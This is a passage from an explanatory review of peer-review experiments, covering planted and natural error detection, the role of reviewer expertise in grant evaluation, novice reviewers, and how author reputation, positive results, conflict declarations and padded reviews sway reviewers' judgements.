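A more serious gap is the lack of data on false positives. The experimenters counted only the planted errors that reviewers found, so the results don't show how often reviewers' other criticisms were wrong. The counts also exclude real faults that reviewers found in the original papers, and published trials often have some.

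None of the three experiments included an unaltered version of the manuscript for comparison. Boudreau suggests that Baxt and colleagues could have varied the number of errors, with none in some copies, and compared how often reviewers rejected each version. This would have shown how much the errors affected the verdict and how often the same reviewers would reject a paper without them. As it is, some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with the errors. Researchers who now test AI reviewers with planted errors face the same problem.

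### Natural errors in a published trial

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than those authors make themselves. Graham Cole and other heart researchers at Imperial College London avoided this problem in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) by using a published paper that was already full of errors. The paper, a study of stem cell treatment for heart failure, had passed peer review. After critics complained about the published study, the journal arranged a second statistical review and decided not to tell readers about the discrepancies.

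They defined a discrepancy as two or more statements that cannot all be true. For example, the paper reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. One measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the paper gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The paper also reported check-ups for patients after they had died or the researchers had lost contact with them.

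Cole and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries to examine the paper's tables and figures for discrepancies. Half were medical students, and the rest ranged from junior doctors to professors. The researchers already knew of 37 discrepancies, and the readers found two more. Readers made 474 of the 10,140 possible detections (39 discrepancies for each of 260 readers), or 4.7%. Most readers (62%) found nothing, although the best found 26. Of the readers, 82% missed the easiest discrepancy, a difference between the two groups of patients at the start of the trial.

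This detection rate is far below the 29% in the BMJ trial, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The readers were mostly young and inexperienced, and those who recorded their time spent a median of only 20 minutes on the task. Many of the discrepancies they were looking for were small inconsistencies in a table, whereas the major errors in the BMJ papers were faults in the study itself.

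Time and experience helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Many readers also did not follow the instructions. Only 30% later described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about what the results might mean, which is closer to how people normally read a paper.

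Early stopping is a weaker objection here, because the readers only had to find discrepancies, not make a recommendation. The scoring was also generous, since a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in it. A real reviewer has other things to assess and gets no hint that anything is wrong, so Cole and colleagues expect detection in ordinary reading to be even lower.

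Even with natural errors, people can disagree about what belongs in the answer key. The original list included statistically significant results that the paper had not marked as significant. Peer reviewers of Cole and colleagues' article objected that most of these were not discrepancies under the strict definition, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. They also could not agree among themselves which of the remaining discrepancies were the most serious.

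Some of the discrepancies may have been typing mistakes that didn't affect the paper's conclusion, but as a group, discrepancies are a warning sign. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found significantly more of them in retracted trial reports than in unretracted ones, though many unretracted reports also contained some.

The study covers a single paper, which the researchers chose because it had so many errors, and its readers were whoever agreed to take part, so it can't give a general detection rate for natural errors. But it doesn't support the idea that reviewers do badly in the BMJ experiments only because planted errors are unusually hard to find.

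### Adding reviewers

Journals don't rely on a single reviewer, so the share of errors that several reviewers find together matters more than the individual rate. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of finding an error, and the reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of *k* reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each reviewer finds an average of 2.58 errors out of nine, *p* is 0.29, and three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%, of the errors. This calculation assumes that every error is equally hard to find. If some errors are obvious and others are obscure, the reviewers will tend to miss the same ones even if they never speak to each other, and in the extreme case all three find the same 29%.

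The middle row of this table is an invented example with the same average of 2.58. In it, each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones.

| Difficulty of the nine errors | Found by one reviewer | Found by three | Found by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 29% | 64% | 97% |
| Three easy, six hard | 29% | 54% | 83% |
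| Everyone finds the same ones | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The study of retracted trial reports gives some idea of how much real readers overlap in what they notice. Three readers checked the same papers and found 479 discrepancies. Most were noticed by only one reader, so the second and third readers were well worth having. All three noticed 14%, nearly as many as the 16% that exactly two noticed. If every discrepancy had been equally hard to spot, all three would have noticed less than a tenth as many as exactly two did. A small number of discrepancies must have been easy to see, and most of the others were hard.

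In a more extreme case, figures in the stem cell paper implied that one patient had class −24.8 heart failure, although there are only four classes of severity, numbered one to four. None of the 260 readers noticed. If each had had the average 4.7% chance of spotting the error, the probability that everyone would miss it was about one in 250,000. Cole and colleagues had found it during a much longer analysis. They estimate that it could take hundreds or thousands of ordinary readers to catch a particular discrepancy, and they want journals to give readers a place to pool what they find.

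## Comparisons of specialists and non-specialists

The discrepancies in the stem cell paper were hard to find, even though spotting them took little more than arithmetic. Other flaws can be spotted only by someone who knows the subject. Researchers have studied how much subject knowledge matters by comparing evaluators who know different amounts about the work. In the one experiment that assigned proposals to evaluators at random, evaluators further from the topic gave higher scores. In other studies, the scores of such evaluators predicted less accurately how the research turned out. Seniority and general training made much less difference than knowledge of the specific topic.

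Most of the non-specialists in these studies were accomplished scientists from neighbouring fields, so the results are a better guide to how well a cardiologist can judge a diabetes proposal than to how well a member of the public can.

### Random assignment of evaluators to proposals

Editors and funders normally choose reviewers for their knowledge, so specialists and non-specialists usually review different papers. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning evaluators to proposals at random. They worked with a US medical school on a competition for research ideas about endocrine disease, which attracted 150 proposals of about six pages each. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers in three roughly equal groups. The first group had published on the disease area, the second had not but had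 a co-author who had, and the third had no connection to it. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what the other evaluators thought.

A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject keywords, and the team compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. They then modelled the score *s* that evaluator *i* gave to proposal *j* as

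*s*ᵢⱼ = *βd*ᵢⱼ + *δ*ᵢ + *η*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *d* is the distance between the evaluator and the topic (from about 0 for the closest pairing to 1 for the most distant), *δ* is the evaluator's general leniency, *η* is the proposal's general appeal and *ε* is noise. Since about 14 people scored each proposal, the team could estimate *β* without knowing which proposals were actually good. It came to 0.86, with a standard error of 0.33. The most distant evaluators therefore gave the same proposal almost a point more than the closest ones did. That is about half a standard deviation of the scores, once differences between proposals and between evaluators are taken out.

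Distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than those of close evaluators, as they would have been if ignorance only made evaluators less certain. Scores also rose steadily with distance, whereas the very closest evaluators should have stood out if specialists were marking down their rivals. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that specialists notice more problems, perhaps because a proposal's promise is easier to see than its practical difficulties. They inferred this from the scores and did not count the problems that each evaluator found. The distant evaluators may have been too generous, or the close ones too harsh.

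Adding more distant evaluators would not solve the problem. Averaging shrinks the noise *ε*, but if everyone on the panel is far from the topic, their errors are correlated and the average keeps the full *βd*.

The team also compared a ranking based on all evaluators with one based only on those closest in expertise. A proposal's position differed by an average of 31.8 places out of 150, compared with 50 for two random orderings. A ranking based on fewer people is noisier, so some of this difference would have appeared even if expertise had no effect. But when the team corrected the close evaluators' scores for personal leniency and distance, their ranking of the best proposals moved even further from the group's. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that specialists saw real differences between strong proposals.

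### Expertise and bias at the NIH

People who know a subject well often have a stake in it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method and gives effect sizes for almost 100,000 applications.

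Li begins with a model of a committee that wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above a threshold *U*. A reviewer from the project's own area gets a private benefit *B* if it is funded, so they recommend it whenever its expected quality is above *U* − *B*. If *B* is small enough, the committee should still follow the reviewer's advice, because the reviewer screens out the worst projects.

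In an invented example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the reviewer sees it exactly, and the committee wants at least 60. A reviewer with a bias of 20 recommends everything above 40. Those projects average 70, so the committee should fund them. If the bias exceeds 40, the recommended projects average less than 60, and the committee should ignore the advice.

A reviewer's expertise helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, whereas bias in applicants' favor helps both. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Li measured the quality of each application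 by the papers that came out of it. This was possible even for rejected applications, because researchers often apply with nearly finished work and publish it anyway.

Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Li measures this ability with a correlation, which was more than 50% higher in those cases. If committees had ignored these connections, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2 to 3%, according to the draft. A summary of the published version, the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), gives about 3%.

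That is a small net benefit, and Li writes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Li's measure of quality, which is partly based on citations, may also make the specialists' judgments look better than they are, because researchers who favour their own area as reviewers probably cite it as authors too.

### Predictions of research results

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) covers 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. The team had individual reviewers' scores, which the NIH destroys for its own reviews, and followed the funded projects until the end of 2023. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal was to the reviewer's own publications, and classed the most similar quarter of reviewer-proposal pairs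 as expert. This standard is demanding enough that, in their example, an endocrinologist is an expert on a proposal about treating pre-diabetes in obese patients but not on one about bowel cancer that resists chemotherapy.

Projects that an expert scored one step worse on a five-step scale went on to produce 20% fewer publications and receive 63% fewer citations. Scores from the other reviewers did not reliably predict either. A second analysis, which measured each reviewer's closeness to the topic on a continuous scale, found a less stark contrast between reviewers. A score one step worse was associated with 31% fewer citations when the reviewer was of average closeness, and 52% fewer when the reviewer was one standard deviation closer. Predictive ability therefore seems to decline gradually as reviewers get further from the topic.

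Experts were usually right when they were negative but made large errors when they were positive, so a close expert's rejection is more informative than their enthusiasm. Franzoni and colleagues could not tell whether experts sincerely overrated their own field or were promoting it. A preference for novel research did not seem to explain the errors.

The foundation's staff chose reviewers partly for their expertise, which weakens the comparison, because mainstream proposals may be both easier to predict and more likely to reach an expert. Also, only funded projects have results to compare with the scores. The statistical correction for this assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win funding but not how the research turns out. A trial registered by Franzoni (2025), *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, would remove the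 first problem by randomly giving each reviewer a proposal that matches their expertise either closely or distantly. Reviewers will predict the proposals' impact, with at least 490 predictions planned.

The three grant studies disagree about whether specialists are harsher or kinder:

| | Boudreau and colleagues | Li | Franzoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evaluators got proposals | At random | Partly by expertise | Partly by expertise |
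| Applicant's identity | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Sign of closeness | Shared subject keywords | Reviewer has cited the applicant | Similar text |
| Treatment by close evaluators | Harsher | More favourable | Slightly more favourable |
| Comparison with later results | No | Yes | Yes |

One explanation is that specialists are harsh on ideas in their own area but kind to people they know. Hiding the applicant's name would then leave only the harshness. Li's measure also captures a connection to a person more than to a topic, since a reviewer may cite someone for work unrelated to the new proposal. This explanation remains a guess because none of the studies varied both whether reviewers saw the applicant's name and how close the proposal was to their expertise.

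A panel could compensate for some of its members' ignorance by deferring to whoever knew most. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts' scores had more influence on funding decisions. But so did the scores of reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature*, and those scores were no better at predicting results. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw scores attributed to other evaluators. The intellectual distance between them and the other evaluators had no measurable effect on how they revised their own scores, but they were more willing to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise it after seeing praise.

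### Junior reviewers, seniority and training

Conferences that need more reviewers usually look for people with publications. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to select reviewers by the quality of a trial review instead. The researchers invited master's students and junior PhD students, mostly at five leading US universities, to review one of 19 machine-learning papers. Of the 134 who did, they chose the 52 whose reviews the papers' authors and other experts judged best. These 52 then reviewed for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, with a senior researcher available to answer questions. Only 12% would have met the conference's requirements for volunteer reviewers.

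The senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing rated each review from 1 to 3, without knowing which group it came from. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and were about two-thirds longer than those of the 3,012 other reviewers, which averaged 2.08. The novices rated their own expertise slightly lower than the other reviewers did (2.83 against 2.98 out of 4) but were just as confident in their reviews.

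These results don't show that novices are better reviewers in general. The researchers had selected the best novices, mentored them and given them an average of 3.0 papers each, compared with 5.4 for the other reviewers. The novices' papers also matched their interests more closely (an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1), so they may have been closer to the topics they reviewed despite having less experience than most reviewers. Junior researchers who volunteered in the ordinary way scored slightly lower than the more senior reviewers whom the organisers had invited (2.02 against 2.11). A review can also impress a senior researcher without catching many errors.

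The selection stage may be more informative than the comparison, because the 52 people selected for writing the best reviews would have been hard to identify from their CVs alone. Of those 52, 37% had reviewed before and 77% had published, compared with 36% and 72% of all 134 participants.

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, found that doctors' training and experience barely predicted the quality of their reviews. They surveyed 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors had rated 2,856 of their reviews on a five-point scale. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers at university hospitals did somewhat better, as did those within ten years of finishing their training. But a model that used all of this information did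 little better than chance. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, it would have identified the acceptable one about 52% of the time. For an excellent and a satisfactory review, the figure was 53%.

One reason may be that the journal had already dropped reviewers who regularly did badly, and its editors rated only 7% of the reviews as unsatisfactory. The editors also considered expertise when assigning manuscripts, so all the reviewers probably knew something about the topic. The study therefore shows that rank and training are poor ways to choose among vetted reviewers, but not that knowledge of the topic is unimportant.

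Earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise mostly agree. At the BMJ, reviewers who were under 40 or had training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Evans and colleagues found a much bigger gap. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor and did not know who the authors were had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these advantages. Only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and three editors rated all the reviews on a new scale, so these extremes are less reliable than the average pattern.

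### Checks that need little knowledge of the topic

A non-specialist can in principle check whether a paper's percentages add up, whether its conclusions match its results, and whether a trial had a proper comparison group. The experiments with the stem cell paper and the invented migraine trial showed that many evaluators don't. Neither experiment compared specialists in the topic with other evaluators, so the idea that non-specialists are just as good at these checks is an inference from what the checks require.

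A trial described by Boudreau gives more direct evidence about people who know a method but not necessarily the subject. At the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, Cobo and colleagues (2007) randomly added a statistical reviewer to some manuscripts' usual clinical reviewers. They scored 115 manuscripts before and after revision on 36 aspects of reporting. Adding a statistical reviewer increased the improvement by 5.5 points, a little under a third of a standard deviation of the initial scores. An earlier trial of 43 manuscripts at the same journal found a gain of 1.35 points, which could have been due to chance.

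Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with librarians at three BMJ journals. Their trial covered 400 reviews of existing research, which depend on a thorough literature search. For half of the manuscripts, editors invited a librarian who specialised in such searches to act as a reviewer. Those manuscripts were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected at the first decision, but the ones that were revised did not report their searches significantly better than the other revised manuscripts. The researchers concluded that the librarians had not measurably improved reporting. Boudreau disagrees, arguing that the rejections were an important effect and may have removed the worst papers before anyone scored the revisions.

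These trials suggest that people outside a subject can help review a paper if they know how to check one part of it. But the papers assigned to a statistician or a librarian also had one more reviewer than the others, so the trials can't show how much of the benefit came from expertise rather than from the extra review.

Non-specialists can sometimes judge whether a finding is plausible. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to assess 27 prominent social-science findings that other teams had since tried to repeat. Participants correctly predicted the outcome 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Accuracy rose to 67% when the researchers told participants how strong the original evidence was. Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude that counterintuitive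 findings are the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

The non-specialists' improvement from 59% to 67% is encouraging, but somebody with statistical knowledge has to assess the evidence first. Social science is also easier for non-specialists to judge because everybody has experience of how people behave. Few people have comparable intuitions about hormones or the training of neural networks. A later section covers experiments in which non-specialists judge answers from AI systems, often in subjects where common sense is little help.

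### Checks that require knowledge of the field

Some claims cannot be assessed from the text alone. Franzoni and colleagues imagine a proposal whose author says a particular method is the best way to solve a problem. An evaluator who doesn't know the method has to trust the author. One who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work, but can't tell whether other teams have a better one unless the proposal mentions those teams. Only someone who knows both the method and the field can see what the author has left out.

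This argument is convincing, but the experiments do not test it directly. Omissions are hard to study because evaluators rarely record which ones they noticed in a proposal, and the grant studies analysed scores instead of comments. Specialists were harsher in Boudreau and colleagues' study and more accurate in Franzoni and colleagues' study, as one would expect if they noticed more omissions and implausible claims. They could also have been better at something else, such as recognising which problems were worth solving.

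Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among the 689 evaluations of proposals from inside the university, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for features such as length and the author's publication record. The reduction was mainly in the scores of the most novel fifth. At lower levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score.

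Specialists penalised novelty about as much as evaluators whose expertise was further from the topic. Knowing the existing research did not visibly help them appreciate departures from it. However, the researchers could not vary novelty at random, and the most unusual proposals may have been less promising. Recognising that an idea is old is a different skill, and a non-specialist is unlikely to notice that someone published nearly the same result five years ago. One NeurIPS committee sometimes noticed such earlier work when the other had not, but none of these studies measured how this ability changes with a reviewer's distance from the topic.

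### Disagreement among mathematicians

Mathematicians disagree even about whether some elementary proofs are valid, although a short proof should be easy for specialists to judge because every step is on the page and there are no hidden data. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

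The researchers then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof an objection that others had raised, and most did not change their minds. If they had overlooked a gap, pointing it out should have persuaded them, so they probably had different standards for how much a proof may leave unstated. The experiment used a single argument, which limits how far the result extends to other proofs. But all the evaluators knew more than enough calculus to follow the argument, and they would not have resolved how much detail to demand by having more expertise.

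## Trials that change the signals around a paper

Reviewers who can't check a claim still have to score the paper, so they may rely on things that are easier to judge, such as who wrote it or whether the treatment worked. Researchers have measured the influence of these signals by sending out the same work with one signal changed. Because the science is the same, any difference in the reviews beyond chance must come from the signal.

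### Positive and negative results

Emerson and colleagues found that reviewers caught fewer errors when a treatment appeared to work. Their experiment used an invented trial of antibiotics in orthopaedic surgery. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, all the fictional patients received a dose before surgery, and half continued with antibiotics for another 24 hours. One regimen worked better in one version of the paper, and neither was clearly better in the other. Surgeons were still debating which regimen to use, so either result would have been useful. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five subtle errors. The researchers sent one version or the other to 238 reviewers at two journals and got 210 reviews back. The reviewers knew that a test paper might arrive that year, but not that this was it.

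Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the other. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They also scored the positive version's methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the two methods sections were identical. The gap in recommendations came mainly from one journal, where 98% recommended publishing the positive version and 71% the other. At the second journal, the rates were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

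Neither version had a surprising result, which can be a good reason to doubt a study's methods. It is more likely that reviewers read less critically when they were satisfied with the conclusion. They were not very critical of either version, since they found only 17% of the errors even in the one with no difference.

An older and smaller experiment tested whether reviewers' own beliefs have a similar effect. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it, which behaviourists generally denied. Of the 75, 67 replied. Some reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and others saw the same results with the labels of two groups of children swapped. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results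 supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it.

A typing error that Mahoney had overlooked provided an unplanned test of attention. The methods section mentioned eight children, which did not fit the design, and the results covered 12. Three of the 12 reviewers who saw the welcome result pointed out the error, compared with ten of the 14 who saw the unwelcome one. Among reviewers who received no results, and so had one fewer clue, five of 14 noticed it. This suggests that the unwelcome result made reviewers more careful, rather than the welcome one making them careless. But Boudreau points out that with groups this small, a few unusually strict or lenient reviewers could have produced the differences.

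The language of a paper may influence reviewers. Science News describes an experiment by Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper with planted errors in English or in their own language. They rated the English version more highly and missed more of its errors. Riis considered this a bias, but errors may also be harder to spot in a foreign language.

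### Famous and unknown authors

In the best-known test of reputation, Peters and Ceci (1982, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*) took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments and resubmitted each one to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". The journals recognised three of the articles and rejected eight of the other nine. Of the 18 reviewers who assessed those nine, 16 recommended rejection.

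Boudreau argues that the experiment does not show that prestige got the articles accepted the first time, since much more than the authors' names had changed. The articles had different reviewers the second time, since anyone who had reviewed one before would probably have recognised it. They were also two and a half to four years older than when first submitted, so their contribution may have looked smaller and their references dated. Reviewers who suspected that an article had already appeared may have recommended rejection without saying why. The invented institutions did not resemble even minor research universities, and may have made reviewers more suspicious than an ordinary unknown academic would have.

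Peters and Ceci had planned to resubmit rejected papers under famous names in the second half of the experiment, but they abandoned this after editors discovered what they were doing and institutions intervened. They also didn't resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison, so nobody knows how many of those the journals would have rejected.

These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If the resubmitted articles had the same chance as any other submission, the journals would reject at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time. But published articles should do better than the average submission. At NeurIPS, a second committee accepted about half of the papers the first had accepted. At that rate, the journals would reject at least eight only 2% of the time. So whether prestige is needed to explain Peters and Ceci's result depends on how consistent the journals' decisions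 were, which the experiment did not measure.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of these problems by using a new paper and assigning the names at random. Vernon Smith, the 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. At the time, Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Neither had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. A finance journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it.

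In the main comparison, all the invitations were anonymous, so the names could not influence who agreed to review. The manuscript then showed Smith as the corresponding author, or Inoua, or nobody. The 313 reviewers in these three groups made the following recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
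| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave better ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues doubt that the reviewers were favouring a friend, because few reviewers are likely to have known Smith personally. The reviewers also could not have hoped for a favour in return, because their reviews were anonymous. The researchers attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others.

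Other groups of reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the name was Smith and 28.5% when it was Inoua. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who learned it later, which offset part of Inoua's disadvantage. Compared with anonymous review, Smith's advantage was statistically significant, but Inoua's remaining disadvantage no longer was.

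A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and the experiment used only one paper. An earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, described by Boudreau, better shows the effect in normal circumstances. Blank (1991) hid the authors' names on half of about 1,500 submissions. The journal accepted 10.6% of these, compared with 14.1% of the others. Anonymity generally hurt authors at near-top and mid-ranked universities most, while those at the top five departments did about equally well either way. This may be because reviewers often recognised famous authors anyway. They guessed the author correctly for about 46% of the anonymous papers.

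Hiding authors' names doesn't always make reviewers stricter. Boudreau notes that in the BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, reviewers who did not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although this result was only borderline significant.

### Conflicts of interest

Journals ask authors to declare conflicts of interest partly so that readers can judge the work more critically. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this works at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which normally doesn't show the declarations to reviewers. For more than three years, the researchers randomly chose which reviewers of each paper saw the declarations. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers, none of whom were given the authors' names.

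Seeing authors' conflict-of-interest declarations had no detectable effect on reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who received the declarations gave papers an average of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the declaration and 2.85 without it, a difference chance could explain. The journal's editors had previously said that a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper, and the trial was large enough to detect one of that size.

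In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received a declaration remembered seeing it. Reviewers considered conflicts of interest important and believed they could correct for the bias once they knew about it. But when John and colleagues asked reviewers who had received a declaration what score they would have given without it, and the other reviewers what score they would have given with one, the answers were almost the same as their actual scores.

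One explanation is that most of the declared conflicts were not very worrying. The form covered grants from governments and universities as well as payments from companies, and only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict had commercial funding. Reviewers mostly disagreed that the authors had significant conflicts. Scores for the commercially funded papers did not change much either (2.88 with the declaration and 2.85 without), but there were too few of these papers to rule out a modest effect.

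Reviewers may also not have known what to do with the information. John and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a reviewer should respond to a serious conflict by recommending rejection, checking the methods more carefully or consulting another expert. Yet knowing who funded a trial can add to what a reviewer learns from the paper, because earlier research found that industry-funded trials are more likely to favour the sponsor's product, even after accounting for study quality.

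### Padded reviews

Editors and conference organisers also have to judge the quality of reviews, often without knowing the paper as well as the reviewer does. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether a review's length influences such judgements. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and made longer versions by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the questions on the review form. This increased the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding new criticism.

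They then asked 458 researchers who had reviewed or handled other papers at the conference to rate one review each, in either its original or its padded form. The evaluators worked in related areas and had access to the paper under review. They gave the padded reviews an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The padded version of a review had a 64% chance of scoring higher than its original, with ties split evenly.

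The evaluators also rated specific qualities of the reviews on a five-point scale. Padding most increased the rating for whether a review covered everything it should, by 0.83 points. It also raised the ratings for how well the reviewer had understood the paper and how well the review supported its claims. The evaluators were volunteers who knew that nothing depended on their ratings, so they may have read less carefully than an editor would.

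These results make it harder to interpret other experiments that use ratings to measure the quality of reviews. In the ICML experiment, for example, the novices' reviews were longer, which may account for some of their higher ratings.

Authors' ratings of reviews are even less reliable. Goldberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and in quality as judged by other evaluators. Authors rated reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than reviews recommending rejection.

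### The case for using reputation

In a commentary on Peters and Ceci's results, the Nobel laureate Rosalyn Yalow asked, "How does one know that the data are not fabricated?" She argued that researchers establish a track record by publishing. A reviewer who can't see the raw data has few other ways to judge whether they are genuine. MedPath's *testing authorship bias peer review*, a registration for a trial of anonymous review, gives another reason to show names, since reviewers can then compare a paper with the author's previous work.

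Boudreau agrees that using reputation can be rational when quality is hidden. Some funders do this openly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, for example, funds investigators rather than individual projects.

A simple model shows when this makes sense. Suppose that papers by authors with a given reputation have an average quality of *μ*, and that a reviewer's own reading of the paper gives an estimate *s*, which may be wrong. The best guess at the paper's quality is then

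*ws* + (1 − *w*)*μ*,

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the reviewer's reading is more reliable. In an invented example, papers by famous authors have an average quality of 70 out of 100, papers by unknown authors average 50, and the reviewer's reading of a particular paper suggests 60.

| Reliability of the reviewer's reading (*w*) | Best guess if the author is famous | Best guess if the author is unknown |
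|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 52 |

An unbiased reviewer would therefore give the same paper different scores depending on its author, and the difference would grow as the reviewer became less able to check the work. The large gap between Smith and Inoua alone doesn't prove that the reviewers were irrational.

Some of the other results are harder to defend this way. Reviewers can see for themselves whether a table is appropriate, so *w* should be close to 1 and the author's name should hardly matter. Yet Huber and colleagues found better ratings for Smith's figures and tables too. Emerson and colleagues' reviewers also had the whole methods section in front of them when they scored it. A busy reviewer might reasonably spend less time checking a paper that is probably good, but should then report less confidence in the methods rather than score them higher.

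The model also assumes that reputation predicts quality. If it does, reviewers who see names should predict quality more accurately than those who don't. Boudreau describes a test by Pleskac and colleagues (2025) in which 112 reviewers scored 530 abstracts submitted to a conference on decision-making. Only some of each abstract's reviewers saw the authors' names. The names should have been especially useful because the abstracts were only 600 words long and gave reviewers little other information.

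Reviewers who saw the names gave higher scores to abstracts with more senior co-authors, but their scores predicted later outcomes no better than those of reviewers who didn't see the names. Among the 108 submissions accepted as talks, neither set of scores predicted audience size, the number of questions or observers' ratings of the talk. Both sets predicted about equally well whether the work would be published. The scores were noisy, so the names may have helped too slightly for the researchers to detect. Even then, an editor who already knows the author's name gains nothing when a reviewer factors it into the score, and may count it twice.

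Reputation takes years to build, and authors can't improve theirs by rewriting a paper, but they have much more control over other signals. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a response to Peters and Ceci, Armstrong (1982) used a review of research on journals to write a sardonic "author's formula" for getting published. Its advice included telling authors to avoid simple methods, full disclosure and clear writing. If reviewers take difficulty as a sign of depth, authors have a reason to make their papers harder to check.

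Some journals let authors choose whether to show their names. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to physics journals that encouraged anonymity but did not require it. Authors with more citations were less likely to remove their names. Reviewers who notice this may treat anonymity as a sign that the author is little known.

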